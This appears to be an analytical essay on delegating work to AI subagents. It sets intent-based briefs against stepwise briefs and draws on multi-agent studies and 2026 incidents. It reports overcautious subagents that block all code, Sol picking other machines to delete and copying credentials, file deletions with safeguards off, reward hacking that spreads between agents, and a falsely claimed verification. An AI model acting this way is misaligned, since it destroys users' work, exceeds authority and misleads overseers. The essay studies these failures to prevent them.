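A proper experiment would use four versions of each brief, with the purpose only, the steps only, both or neither. The desired result, constraints and background would stay the same. In half the tasks, the material would contain a surprise that made one step wrong. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in success from 80% to 85% would take about 900 runs with the purpose and 900 without it. The same 1,800 runs could also measure the average effect of the steps. Finding out whether the purpose matters more when steps are present would take about four times as many runs for an effect of the same size. An experiment on this scale would be a modest expense for a company that runs agents all day, but it would be far larger than Writer's comparison, which used 22 tasks,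 or ChatDev's, which used 32 programs.

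## Whether subagents with latitude act coherently

Prescribing a step helps a single subagent if the orchestrator is less likely to be wrong than the subagent. Several subagents can also fail because their decisions conflict, even when each decision is good on its own. The usual objection to latitude is that it makes such conflicts more common.

### A test for coherence

Coherence depends on how the subagents' work fits together. A fault is one of coherence if each part would have worked with a different version of the other. In the payment job, one subagent used the name "payment pending" and another used "awaiting confirmation". Either name would have worked if both had used it, so this is a coherence fault. Sending a patient's unsigned consultation note is not, because it is wrong whatever the other subagents do.

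A reviewer who checks each subagent's work only against its own brief will miss incoherence between subagents, since both halves of the payment job would pass. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues make the same point about safety in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025): "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They were writing about systems in which one organization controls every agent, so the problem can arise without rival owners. Wasted effort is a milder fault, as when two of Anthropic's research subagents investigated the same supply chains in 2025 and duplicated work without contradicting each other.

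### The Sinai campaign of 1956

Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli army in the 1956 war against Egypt, gave his brigades great latitude. He said he could point to the Suez Canal on a map and give a commander the target, the line of advance and 48 hours to get there. The commander was to report his progress but not ask for more men, arms or vehicles, because there weren't any.

These orders left Dayan with almost no influence once the fighting began. On one occasion, a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later wrote that the emphasis on improvisation, without strong control, had made the army's "capacity for misadventure" limitless.

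The watching brigade did not necessarily disobey anyone. Dayan specified a target, a route and a deadline, but not what the brigades were meant to achieve together, so his orders gave a commander no reason to help a neighbour. They were therefore a poor example of intent-based specification, although they left the method open. The failure to coordinate also didn't lose the campaign. Israel took most of the Sinai in about a week, though Egypt was also facing a British and French attack.

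### How far two subagents should adapt

Economists have studied this problem in firms. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's team theory concerns people who share a goal but have different information. Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek later analysed a firm with two divisions that must adapt to local conditions and coordinate with each other. A simplified version of their problem shows how much latitude two subagents should use.

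Suppose one subagent chooses *a*₁, the length of time the shop's code keeps retrying a payment, and another chooses *a*₂, the wait that the customer messages promise. Each finds a local condition, *t*₁ or *t*₂, that would be its ideal choice if the other part didn't matter. Measure everything from the orchestrator's best guess, so that the conditions have mean 0, and let them be independent with variance *v*. The loss to the user is

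(*a*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *t*₂)² + *d*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

The number *d* is the weight of a mismatch between the parts relative to a poor local fit. If both subagents follow a fixed plan and choose 0, the parts match perfectly but fit their conditions badly, and the average loss is 2*v*. If each adapts fully and chooses its own *t*, the local fit is perfect, but the mismatch produces an average loss of 2*dv*.

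The subagents can also adapt partially, each choosing a fraction *k* of its own ideal, so that *a*ᵢ = *kt*ᵢ. The two local gaps then add 2(1 − *k*)²*v* to the expected loss, and the mismatch adds 2*dk*²*v*. The expected loss is smallest when *k* = 1/(1 + *d*), where it equals 2*vd*/(1 + *d*). When *d* = 1, each subagent should move halfway to its ideal. The expected loss is then *v*, half the loss from either the fixed plan or full adaptation.

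If each subagent also knew the other's condition, the best they could do is 2*vd*/(1 + 2*d*). The table compares the four arrangements:

| *d* | Fixed plan | Full adaptation | Best partial adaptation | Both conditions known |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.25 | 2*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.33*v* |
| 1 | 2*v* | 2*v* | *v* | 0.67*v* |
| 9 | 2*v* | 18*v* | 1.8*v* | 0.95*v* |

When the parts hardly need to match, the subagents can do nearly as well without talking to each other. When the parts must match closely, partial latitude barely improves on a fixed plan, but knowing both conditions halves the loss. In that case, the orchestrator should either fix the value itself or let one agent that knows both conditions choose it.

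Partial latitude works only if the subagents know *d*, and a subagent with a brief about retry code has no obvious way to learn it. If *d* is 9 and both subagents believe it is 1, each goes halfway and the loss is 5*v*, 2.5 times the fixed plan's loss. Partial adaptation beats the fixed plan only while *k* is below 2/(1 + *d*). A brief can convey *d* in words, for instance by saying that the checkout page will show customers whatever retry period the code uses.

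The model doesn't fit the choice of status names well. Names either match or they don't, so two subagents can't compromise between "payment pending" and "awaiting confirmation". Local conditions also hardly matter to the choice of a name, so the orchestrator loses almost nothing by specifying it. Both subagents in the model also have the same goal. In Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's firm, each manager favours his own division, but leaving decisions to the managers can be better than centralizing them, however important coordination is, if their interests are close enough.

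### Implicit decisions in software

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued in June 2025 that most developers should not build multi-agent systems. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes his two principles: agents should share full traces of their work, not just individual messages, and "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

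Yan's example was a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. As *Cognition / Devin* retells it, one subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game, and the orchestrator has to combine them. Yan thinks copying the user's request into both briefs would not be enough, because in a real system the main agent has already used tools and made decisions that affect how a subagent should read its task. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares the arrangement to a game of telephone.

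The example mixes two problems. A Mario background is arguably a misreading of the task, and a better brief could have prevented it. A good background and a good bird in clashing styles would be a clearer example of incoherence. An orchestrator can settle the style in advance, but it can't list every decision that a subagent will make without noticing. This is Yan's strongest point, and it applies to detailed briefs too, since any list of steps leaves some choices open. Yan argued from experience, without measurements. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) later provided supporting evidence, reporting that two models working together did worse than one alone.

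Cognition has since narrowed its objection. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) introduced a main agent that divides a large task among other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. The main agent monitors them, resolves conflicts between their work and compiles the results. In April 2026, Yan wrote that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works. Cognition's blog summarizes these as systems "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that many agents may advise but only one at a time changes the code.

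ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* (2026) describes the main uses of multi-agent systems: one agent reviews another's code, a cheap model consults an expensive one on hard questions, and a manager coordinates agents on larger tasks. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. A reviewer can have wide latitude without much risk to coherence, because the agent writing the code can reject advice that doesn't fit. Coherence is harder to maintain among Devins coordinated by a manager, because they write in parallel. Their implicit decisions can still conflict, and the manager has to notice the conflicts.

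### Which tasks suit a team

How much splitting a job hurts performance depends heavily on how closely its parts depend on one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them against each other. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches. The single agent and the teams all had the same tools and total computation, so each team member had fewer turns than the agent working alone.

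These are the changes in average score relative to the single agent on three of the benchmarks:

| Team | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Software repair |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Independent | +57% | −70.0% | −14.9% |
| Centralized | +80.8% | −50.3% | −3.1% |
| Decentralized | +74.5% | −41.5% | −5.4% |
| Hybrid | +73.1% | −39.1% | −2.1% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or examined operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. A single agent needed three actions to craft a wall: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to the crafting, and it spent much of its budget on messages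 about the job.

An orchestrator cut the loss from 70% to 50% in Minecraft, but it didn't always help. On command-line tasks, centralized teams scored 19% below the single agent, while independent teams scored about 2% above it. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 problems per configuration, so the small differences there mean little.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread through each team's work compared with a single agent's, and got a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. This factor is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, but teams' actual error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams, the factor did not significantly predict performance.

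The most useful predictor was how well one agent did alone. Above a success rate of about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to help. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of the configurations for software repair and command-line work. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule rather than a universal principle. The newest of the nine models in the main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models probably pass 45% on many more tasks. The researchers didn't vary how much latitude the briefs gave, so the results are more relevant to whether to split a job than to how to specify the pieces.

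### When nobody looks after the whole

Incoherence can also come from subagents that keep too strictly to their own parts. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and, at $4,000 to treat a patient and $500 to discharge one, the budget covered treatment for only 14.

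The manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder, and the coders couldn't message one another. With some models, the team's programs caught far fewer cases than the single agent's over about 30 runs of each arrangement. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 with the other two. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model performs alone, or even from the same team's results on another task.

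Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. In the teams, it was less common for any agent to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result fell just short of significance. Like the watching brigade in Sinai, the coders often kept to their assignments while the joint effort went badly.

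The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news, it is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
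| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document was a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the job and gave to every coder. Each helped on some tasks and with some models, but only the two together helped reliably. The effect of group chat varied widely. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6.

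The gap did not reliably close when the agents reviewed one another's modules, even with instructions to look for safety problems, or when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole. Adding the same statement of purpose to every brief may therefore not produce coherence, because eight agents who all know the purpose may each leave it to the others. The lead needed both the purpose and the authority to act outside its own module, which meant giving one subagent more latitude than the rest.

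Catching more sepsis cases raised the score but also exceeded the budget by more, so a higher score did not necessarily mean better work. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's compromise as the standard and measured how far the team departed from it. The direction of the gap is still worrying, because a missed case was fatal. The researchers tested only Claude models.

### Agents that share a resource

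*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single coordinator in 77 scenarios across four settings. Each agent in a team served a different user, and all of them drew on one resource, while the coordinator served every user. An orchestrator's subagents serve the same user, so the gaps between the teams and the coordinator are probably larger than an orchestrator should expect, and the paper's remedies are more relevant here.

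In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and a team that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Participation fell as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

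In another scenario, four agents each had a code change to merge before a release, with too little testing capacity for all of them. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, against 92% for the coordinator, largely because the teams didn't merge the most valuable changes first. When a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead told them to drop the last change, the team reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order, so a shared ranking was enough to coordinate them. The tests of these remedies were small, though, with five runs per scenario for the version with a lead.

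Agents at a clinic needed firmer rules. Urgent patients called when the clinic was fully booked, and each patient's agent had to free a slot by rebooking a routine appointment. Many agents instead offered a waitlist place or a later date. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With Opus 5, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator did not receive these instructions and might have improved with them too. The instructions are closer to constraints and priorities than to a full procedure, although "book before ending the call" prescribes when to act.

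The last setting shows why a channel for messages may not be enough. Personal assistants placed group orders in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead place the order raised the rate to just 47%.

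### Interfaces, context and integration

Developers have three main ways to protect coherence while giving subagents latitude. They can define shared interfaces where the parts meet, share context so that subagents see one another's decisions, and make one central agent responsible for integrating the finished whole.

Interfaces add the least overhead, and they suit decisions with a high *d*. *The Code Agent Orchestra* gives the example of an orchestrator that divides the work on a bookmarks manager among three subagents. One builds the database, another writes the rules for valid input, and each writes a short report. The third reads both reports before it builds the part that connects them. If the reports are accurate, it can work from what the others decided and doesn't have to guess, for example, the name of a database field. But the first two could still disagree about, say, the longest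 permitted web address, and the third would have to spot the conflict.

The orchestrator can settle such points in advance only if it has information about them, so it may need to have the code inspected first. Specifying interfaces also doesn't guarantee properties that depend on how the parts work together. For example, eight modules can exchange data in the right format and still produce a program that misses half the patients with sepsis.

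Shared context should help with decisions that nobody thought to specify, but the results so far for group chat and unread messages are uneven. Sharing also uses up the context windows that subagents are supposed to keep clear. Agents may also fail to pass on what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, several capable models withheld information even though they were told to maximize the group's revenue and gained nothing by withholding it. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. None of these experiments gave agents complete traces of one another's work, so Yan's advice to share full traces remains largely untested.

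Even agents that have the same information may not coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with nine jobs and two options, one able to handle six jobs and the other two. In all 24 trials in which copies of one model saw the same record of an earlier success, every copy chose the larger option, so the group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight. Coherence sometimes requires agents to act differently, and identical agents with identical context have no basis for doing so. An orchestrator can solve this by assigning two agents to the smaller option.

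The evidence best supports central integration when the integrator has information and authority. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead could run the whole program and change any file, but the lead in the group orders could place the order and often hadn't read the request. An integrator adds overhead and can become a bottleneck, which may be why centralized teams did badly on Kim and colleagues' command-line tasks.

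These remedies weaken the objection to latitude, but they require the orchestrator to specify more than a purpose. In the payment job, the orchestrator would set the status name and the 24-hour limit for all subagents, and tell the one writing the retry code that the customer messages depend on the retry schedule. The subagent responsible for the tests could be the integrator. The orchestrator would ask it to simulate a dropped connection during a payment, check that the customer pays once and sees an accurate message, and correct the retry code or the messages if not.

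## When a subagent reads the goal differently

The brigade that watched its neighbours fight in Sinai, and the coders whose program missed patients with sepsis, failed at the boundaries between jobs. A subagent can also go wrong inside its own job, with a complete brief, by doing something the user would reject. There are four main causes, and each needs a different remedy. In the payment job, they might look like this:

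| Cause | What the subagent does |
| :- | :- |
| Ambiguous purpose | It keeps retrying a card that the bank refused for lack of funds, because an empty account is a "temporary reason" |
| A subgoal that displaces the goal | Asked to review the retry code for double charges, it rejects every version because it can't rule them out completely, so the shop keeps losing orders |
| Overeagerness | After finishing the retry code, it finds 300 old orders whose payments failed and charges those cards too |
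| Different aims | It makes the code recognize the test system and report success there, because its training rewarded passing tests |

A developer who sees only the result may not know which cause produced it. Rerunning the task with one change at a time can help identify the cause. If adding a definition of "temporary" stops the behaviour, the purpose was ambiguous. If a reminder of the overall goal stops it, a subgoal had displaced that goal. If an explicit ban stops it, the subagent was overeager. If the subagent knows the goal and the ban and could comply but still doesn't, it probably has different aims.

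### An ambiguous purpose

The shop owner was thinking of dropped connections when they mentioned payments that fail for a temporary reason. But an empty bank account can also be temporary, because the customer may soon be paid, so a subagent that retries the card every morning for a week has a defensible reading of the brief.

A step such as "retry only when the connection fails" would remove the ambiguity from the brief, but the orchestrator would have to choose between the readings itself and might choose wrongly, as GPT-5 did when it turned a novel into a song. The subagent would then have no reason to question the choice. A constraint has the same limitation, because the orchestrator can only ban a reading it has noticed.

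The orchestrator can decide a few borderline cases with little effort, for example by writing "A dropped connection counts as temporary, and a refusal by the bank doesn't." For readings nobody anticipated, it can have the subagent state its understanding of the task before starting. If there is a 10% chance that the subagent has misunderstood, and redoing the work would take an hour, this check is worth making whenever it takes less than six minutes.

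### A subgoal that takes over

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call it "goal drift" when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. Each action can look reasonable on its own. In one of their examples, a search agent that needed an actress's name found it in its first search, but made three more searches about the same film instead of moving on.

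In a team, an agent can put its own role ahead of the shared goal. In one example, a verifier repeatedly rejected answers the searchers had already found, causing many rounds of revision. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the verifier giving too much weight to its own goal of accepting only answers beyond doubt. Such rejections can make an otherwise successful run fail.

A constraint can cause this problem as well as prevent others. No test can prove that code will never break the rule "Never charge a customer twice," so a subagent reviewing the code might block every version. Knowing the rule's purpose would help it see that this also harms the shop, but it still wouldn't know how much evidence is enough. A step makes that clearer: "Simulate a dropped connection at each stage of a payment, and approve the code if the customer pays exactly once every time."

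Shen and colleagues tried to correct drift from outside, with a "steering agent" that sees the overall goal and the work so far. After each update, it makes a brief judgement about whether to intervene. If it decides to, it reasons at greater length and writes an intervention. To train it, they returned to points partway through earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and compared the final scores with those of runs that continued without intervention.

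The yes-or-no judgement is trained to rank moments by how much an intervention changes the outcome, measured as the average of |*R* − *b*| over the interventions tried, where *R* is the mean score after an intervention and *b* is the mean score without one. Because of the absolute value, a moment when interventions do harm can rank as high as one when they help. The longer reasoning therefore has to produce a good intervention, or the agent will do damage at the moments when interventions affect the outcome most.

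Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained agent raised scores by 6.7 points while intervening slightly less than once per task. When it intervened most often, the gain was 17.1 points. An untrained model in the same role added only 1.8 points. It also lowered the score of a team of five specialized agents, which the trained agent raised by 5.3 points.

These scores measure correct answers, not drift, so some of the gain may come from having a second model think about the question. The untrained model's results are more useful to someone writing briefs. That model was given the overall goal and still wasn't very good at judging when and how to intervene, so repeating the goal in a brief may not be enough to stop a subagent from drifting either.

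### Treating whatever isn't forbidden as allowed

Charging 300 old cards would serve the stated purpose of the payment job, because it would recover orders the shop had lost. It would also infuriate customers who have since bought the goods elsewhere. Stating the purpose more clearly wouldn't help and might encourage the subagent to charge the cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes this failure in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness and to reading instructions permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

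OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5 by taking the openings of its own staff's coding sessions and having each model continue them with simulated tools. A monitor graded the last turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size in real internal use, though it describes the absolute rates as low. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

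In one real case, a user authorized Sol to delete three named remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine.

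The virtual machine case suggests that detailed instructions don't always prevent overreach. The user had specified the action and its exact targets, but Sol improvised when the instruction turned out to be impossible. Giving a reason might have helped. If the user had added that the three machines were idle, the running processes would have been a sign that Sol had the wrong ones.

A ban on charging old orders would protect the shop's customers only if the orchestrator thought of it in advance. A broader rule would be "Do only what this task requires, and list anything else worth doing in your report." But the subagent would still have to judge what the task requires, and copying the credentials was arguably required to keep the job running. The brief should therefore also require approval for any new access and for anything hard to undo. Software can enforce this by checking each action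 against the user's original request, as Xu and colleagues did.

Wording can also make overeagerness worse. OpenAI observed that the effects could be more pronounced when standing prompts emphasized persistence. An orchestrator that ends its briefs with "keep going until this works" may therefore make its subagents more likely to overstep.

### The July 2026 deletions

On 10 July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released the day before, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to Xu and colleagues, he had asked Codex to clean up one project directory. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) records that Codex was running Sol in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra, and that a subagent assigned to review the work deleted his home directory, where a Mac keeps the user's personal files. Shumer stopped the command too late to save most of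 the files.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, responded for OpenAI in a statement dated 16 July, the core of which Willison (2026) reproduces. Sottiaux was addressing "a handful of reports" and said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off both the sandbox, which restricts what an agent can touch, and an automatic review that rejects high-risk actions. The model tried to redefine HOME, which normally points to the user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder. It then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the home directory instead. A plausible explanation is that the model ran the deletion somewhere the new definition hadn't taken effect, so HOME still pointed to the real directory.

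Xu and colleagues present the case as an example of authority lost in delegation, and say that OpenAI traced it to access that the user's request had never authorized. The quoted statement doesn't fully support that claim, and Shumer acknowledged that he had turned on full access himself. Giving a program access to every file isn't the same as asking it to delete them, so Xu and colleagues are right that he hadn't authorized the deletion. But if OpenAI's account is correct, the subagent made a slip while carrying out a reasonable step, rather than reading the goal differently. A brief that said "delete only your own temporary files" might not have helped, because the subagent was apparently trying to do just that.

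In a second case from the same week, overeagerness and a faulty handoff together led to a deletion. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Sol completed a task correctly for the developer Joey Kudish, then started a clean-up he hadn't requested. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish later restored them from backups. Telling Sol to do nothing beyond the task might have prevented this deletion, though probably not Shumer's.

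OpenAI said Codex shouldn't behave this way even with the protections off. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), OpenAI planned to revise the developer's instructions to the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the surrounding software. Only the first is a change of wording. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to stop them overwriting users' work. It had trained GPT-5.6 to manage without those instructions, and Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding such overwrites.

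Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar accident with an Anthropic model, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. A sandbox that kept the agent out of the home directory would have protected the files in all these cases, whatever caused the deletion.

### Rules that agents break anyway

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested what agents do when breaking a stated rule helps them pass. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test was faulty, with instructions not to write code to pass that test. The honest options were to report the faulty test or to write correct code and fail it. When agents worked alone, 7% of those running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, broke the rule.

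Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was empty and agents had nothing to imitate, 33% cheated (133 of 408). Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence and an empty file cheated in 44% of cases (30 of 68).

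The sentence only told agents what would count as success, as most briefs do, and didn't permit cheating. Some agents may have read it as an exception to the ban, which would make the instructions ambiguous. But the result would also be expected if training had taught the models to produce whatever passes. In the payment job, "you are done when the tests pass" could have the same effect. A safer version would be "you are done when the code is correct; report any test that seems wrong", though Vaid's result doesn't show how well that would work.

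The cheating also spread between agents. Across 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents, Vaid found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

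This complicates the advice to share context so that subagents act coherently. A shared record of everyone's work includes bad examples as well as useful decisions. An orchestrator could share only the decisions that others depend on, such as the name "payment pending" and the 24-hour limit, and keep the subagents' code and test results separate. The subagents would lose some of the benefit of seeing full traces, but they would have fewer chances to copy each other's shortcuts.

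Cheating to pass a test is very different from pursuing a hidden plan. OpenAI reserves severity level 4 for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and had not observed any by Sol. It found, however, that Sol had updated a research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified when it knew this was false. Stating the purpose more clearly or adding another ban seems unlikely to prevent that, since almost every model can already tell that fabricated results are unwelcome.

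### Whether detailed instructions are safer

All these failures require the subagent to have some discretion, which is the main argument for detailed instructions. A subagent that follows a list of steps has no vague purpose to misread and no reason to charge old cards. If its aims differ from the user's, it has fewer ways to pursue them. The orchestrator can also check the subagent's actions against the list and notice any unexpected ones.

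The best-known reply draws on the economics of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares specifying a goal for an AI system to writing a contract. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every possible situation. Practically all contracts are, because nobody can foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter.

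In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker with an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase. People work under such contracts all the time because law, custom and common sense supply the missing terms. Adding more instructions leaves fewer gaps but can't eliminate them, so a subagent that reads its instructions literally will also diverge from what the user wants.

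The reply is sound, but it applies to lists of bans as much as to lists of steps, so it doesn't establish that intent-based briefs are safer. Both kinds of brief have gaps, and the outcome depends on what the subagent does when it reaches one. Literal reading is safer when stopping does no harm. With the virtual machines, a literal reader would have reported that it couldn't find the three names and stopped, and nobody would have lost any work. Literal reading is more dangerous when the instructions contain the mistake. A literal reader of the stepwise payment brief would follow its flawed fifth step, whereas a subagent that knew the purpose could object.

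Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing mainly about systems that maximize a reward specified by their designers. Language models have learned much about custom and common sense from text, so most would steer around the vase. Judging by Sol, their more typical failure is to interpret gaps in their instructions too permissively.

A subagent shown only detailed steps may also be unable to see that the whole task is harmful. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting harmful requests between a lead agent and a subagent that saw only its own instruction. Splitting made full completion more common with four of six models and less common with two, though missing context may not be the only reason. An orchestrator that states the purpose honestly at least gives the subagent grounds to refuse.

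### Failing a task before breaking a rule

Microsoft has proposed that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, which would apply to a subagent that can't finish its task by permitted means. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that this rule is part of a draft code the company published for its own models in September. The code also requires models to accept shutdown, and it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

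This limits the subagent's latitude without prescribing a method. The subagent can try any approach the rules allow, and if none works, it stops. Under such a rule, Sol would have reported in one case that it couldn't find the three virtual machines, and in the other that the data-processing job couldn't read its files. The reports would have been mildly annoying, but both users would have been better off.

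The rule also has gaps. A subagent that charges 300 old cards isn't working around anything if no rule mentions old orders, so the brief should tell it not to take unrequested actions by default. Assuming the deletion of Shumer's files was an accident, the rule wouldn't have prevented it either, because a model can apply the rule only when it detects that it is about to cross a limit. Nor does the rule help when the purpose is ambiguous, since each reading can look permissible.

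It would also leave more tasks unfinished. Some of those failures would be needless, because a cautious model may see a rule where there isn't one. OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect the opposite of overreach, in which an agent avoids a task by asking for confirmation it doesn't need. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. So nobody knows how well its models will follow the rule or how much work will be left unfinished because of it.

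An orchestrator can write this instruction without waiting for Microsoft: "If you can't finish within these limits, stop and report what blocked you. An unfinished task is an acceptable result." Sun and colleagues' repaired handoffs offer some support for this, since a plain statement that the work must stop was the only addition whose removal brought back some forbidden actions.

The orchestrator then has to treat a failed task as acceptable too. Suppose 2% of subagents would work around a rule, the other 98% would stop and report, and the orchestrator gives the same brief to a fresh subagent after each failure. Within 20 attempts, there is a one-in-three chance that a subagent will complete the task by breaking the rule. Retrying until something works therefore selects for the behaviour the orchestrator was trying to prevent. The orchestrator should change the brief or go back to the user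 after the first or second report of the same obstacle.

### What wording cannot fix

Better wording can remove ambiguity and reduce drift and overeagerness, but it helps much less if the subagent's aims differ from the user's. Such a subagent can learn from a clearly stated purpose what the user hopes to see, which may help it produce work that only looks right. It can also follow a constraint only while somebody is checking.

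Some protection therefore has to come from outside the brief, such as a sandbox or withheld payment credentials. Vaid's results are a reason not to use other subagents as the only check, especially if they have seen one another's work.

Restricting access doesn't make the finished work trustworthy, though. A subagent could stay inside its sandbox and write retry code that passes every visible test but charges some customers twice, and the shop would then install that code itself. The owner therefore needs tests that the subagent can neither see nor edit. Before giving a model latitude, a developer should also test it on tasks where cheating is possible and seems likely to be rewarded. A subagent that behaved well in those tests might still behave differently on the real job, particularly if it could tell the two apart.

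## Predictability and auditability

Detailed steps seem to make it easier to predict what a subagent will do and to check afterwards what it did, because a reviewer can compare its actions with the steps. But they are weaker evidence that the work will have the intended result. The owner of a web shop, for example, mainly wants to know whether customers will pay only once.

### Predicting actions and predicting results

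Predictability can mean knowing which actions a subagent will take, or knowing whether its result will be acceptable. If 20 subagents follow the stepwise payment brief exactly, their actions are easy to predict, but all 20 write code that can charge a customer twice. If they receive the intent-based brief instead, some will use idempotency keys and others will look up the earlier charge. The orchestrator can't predict which method each will use, but it may still have good reason to expect working code.

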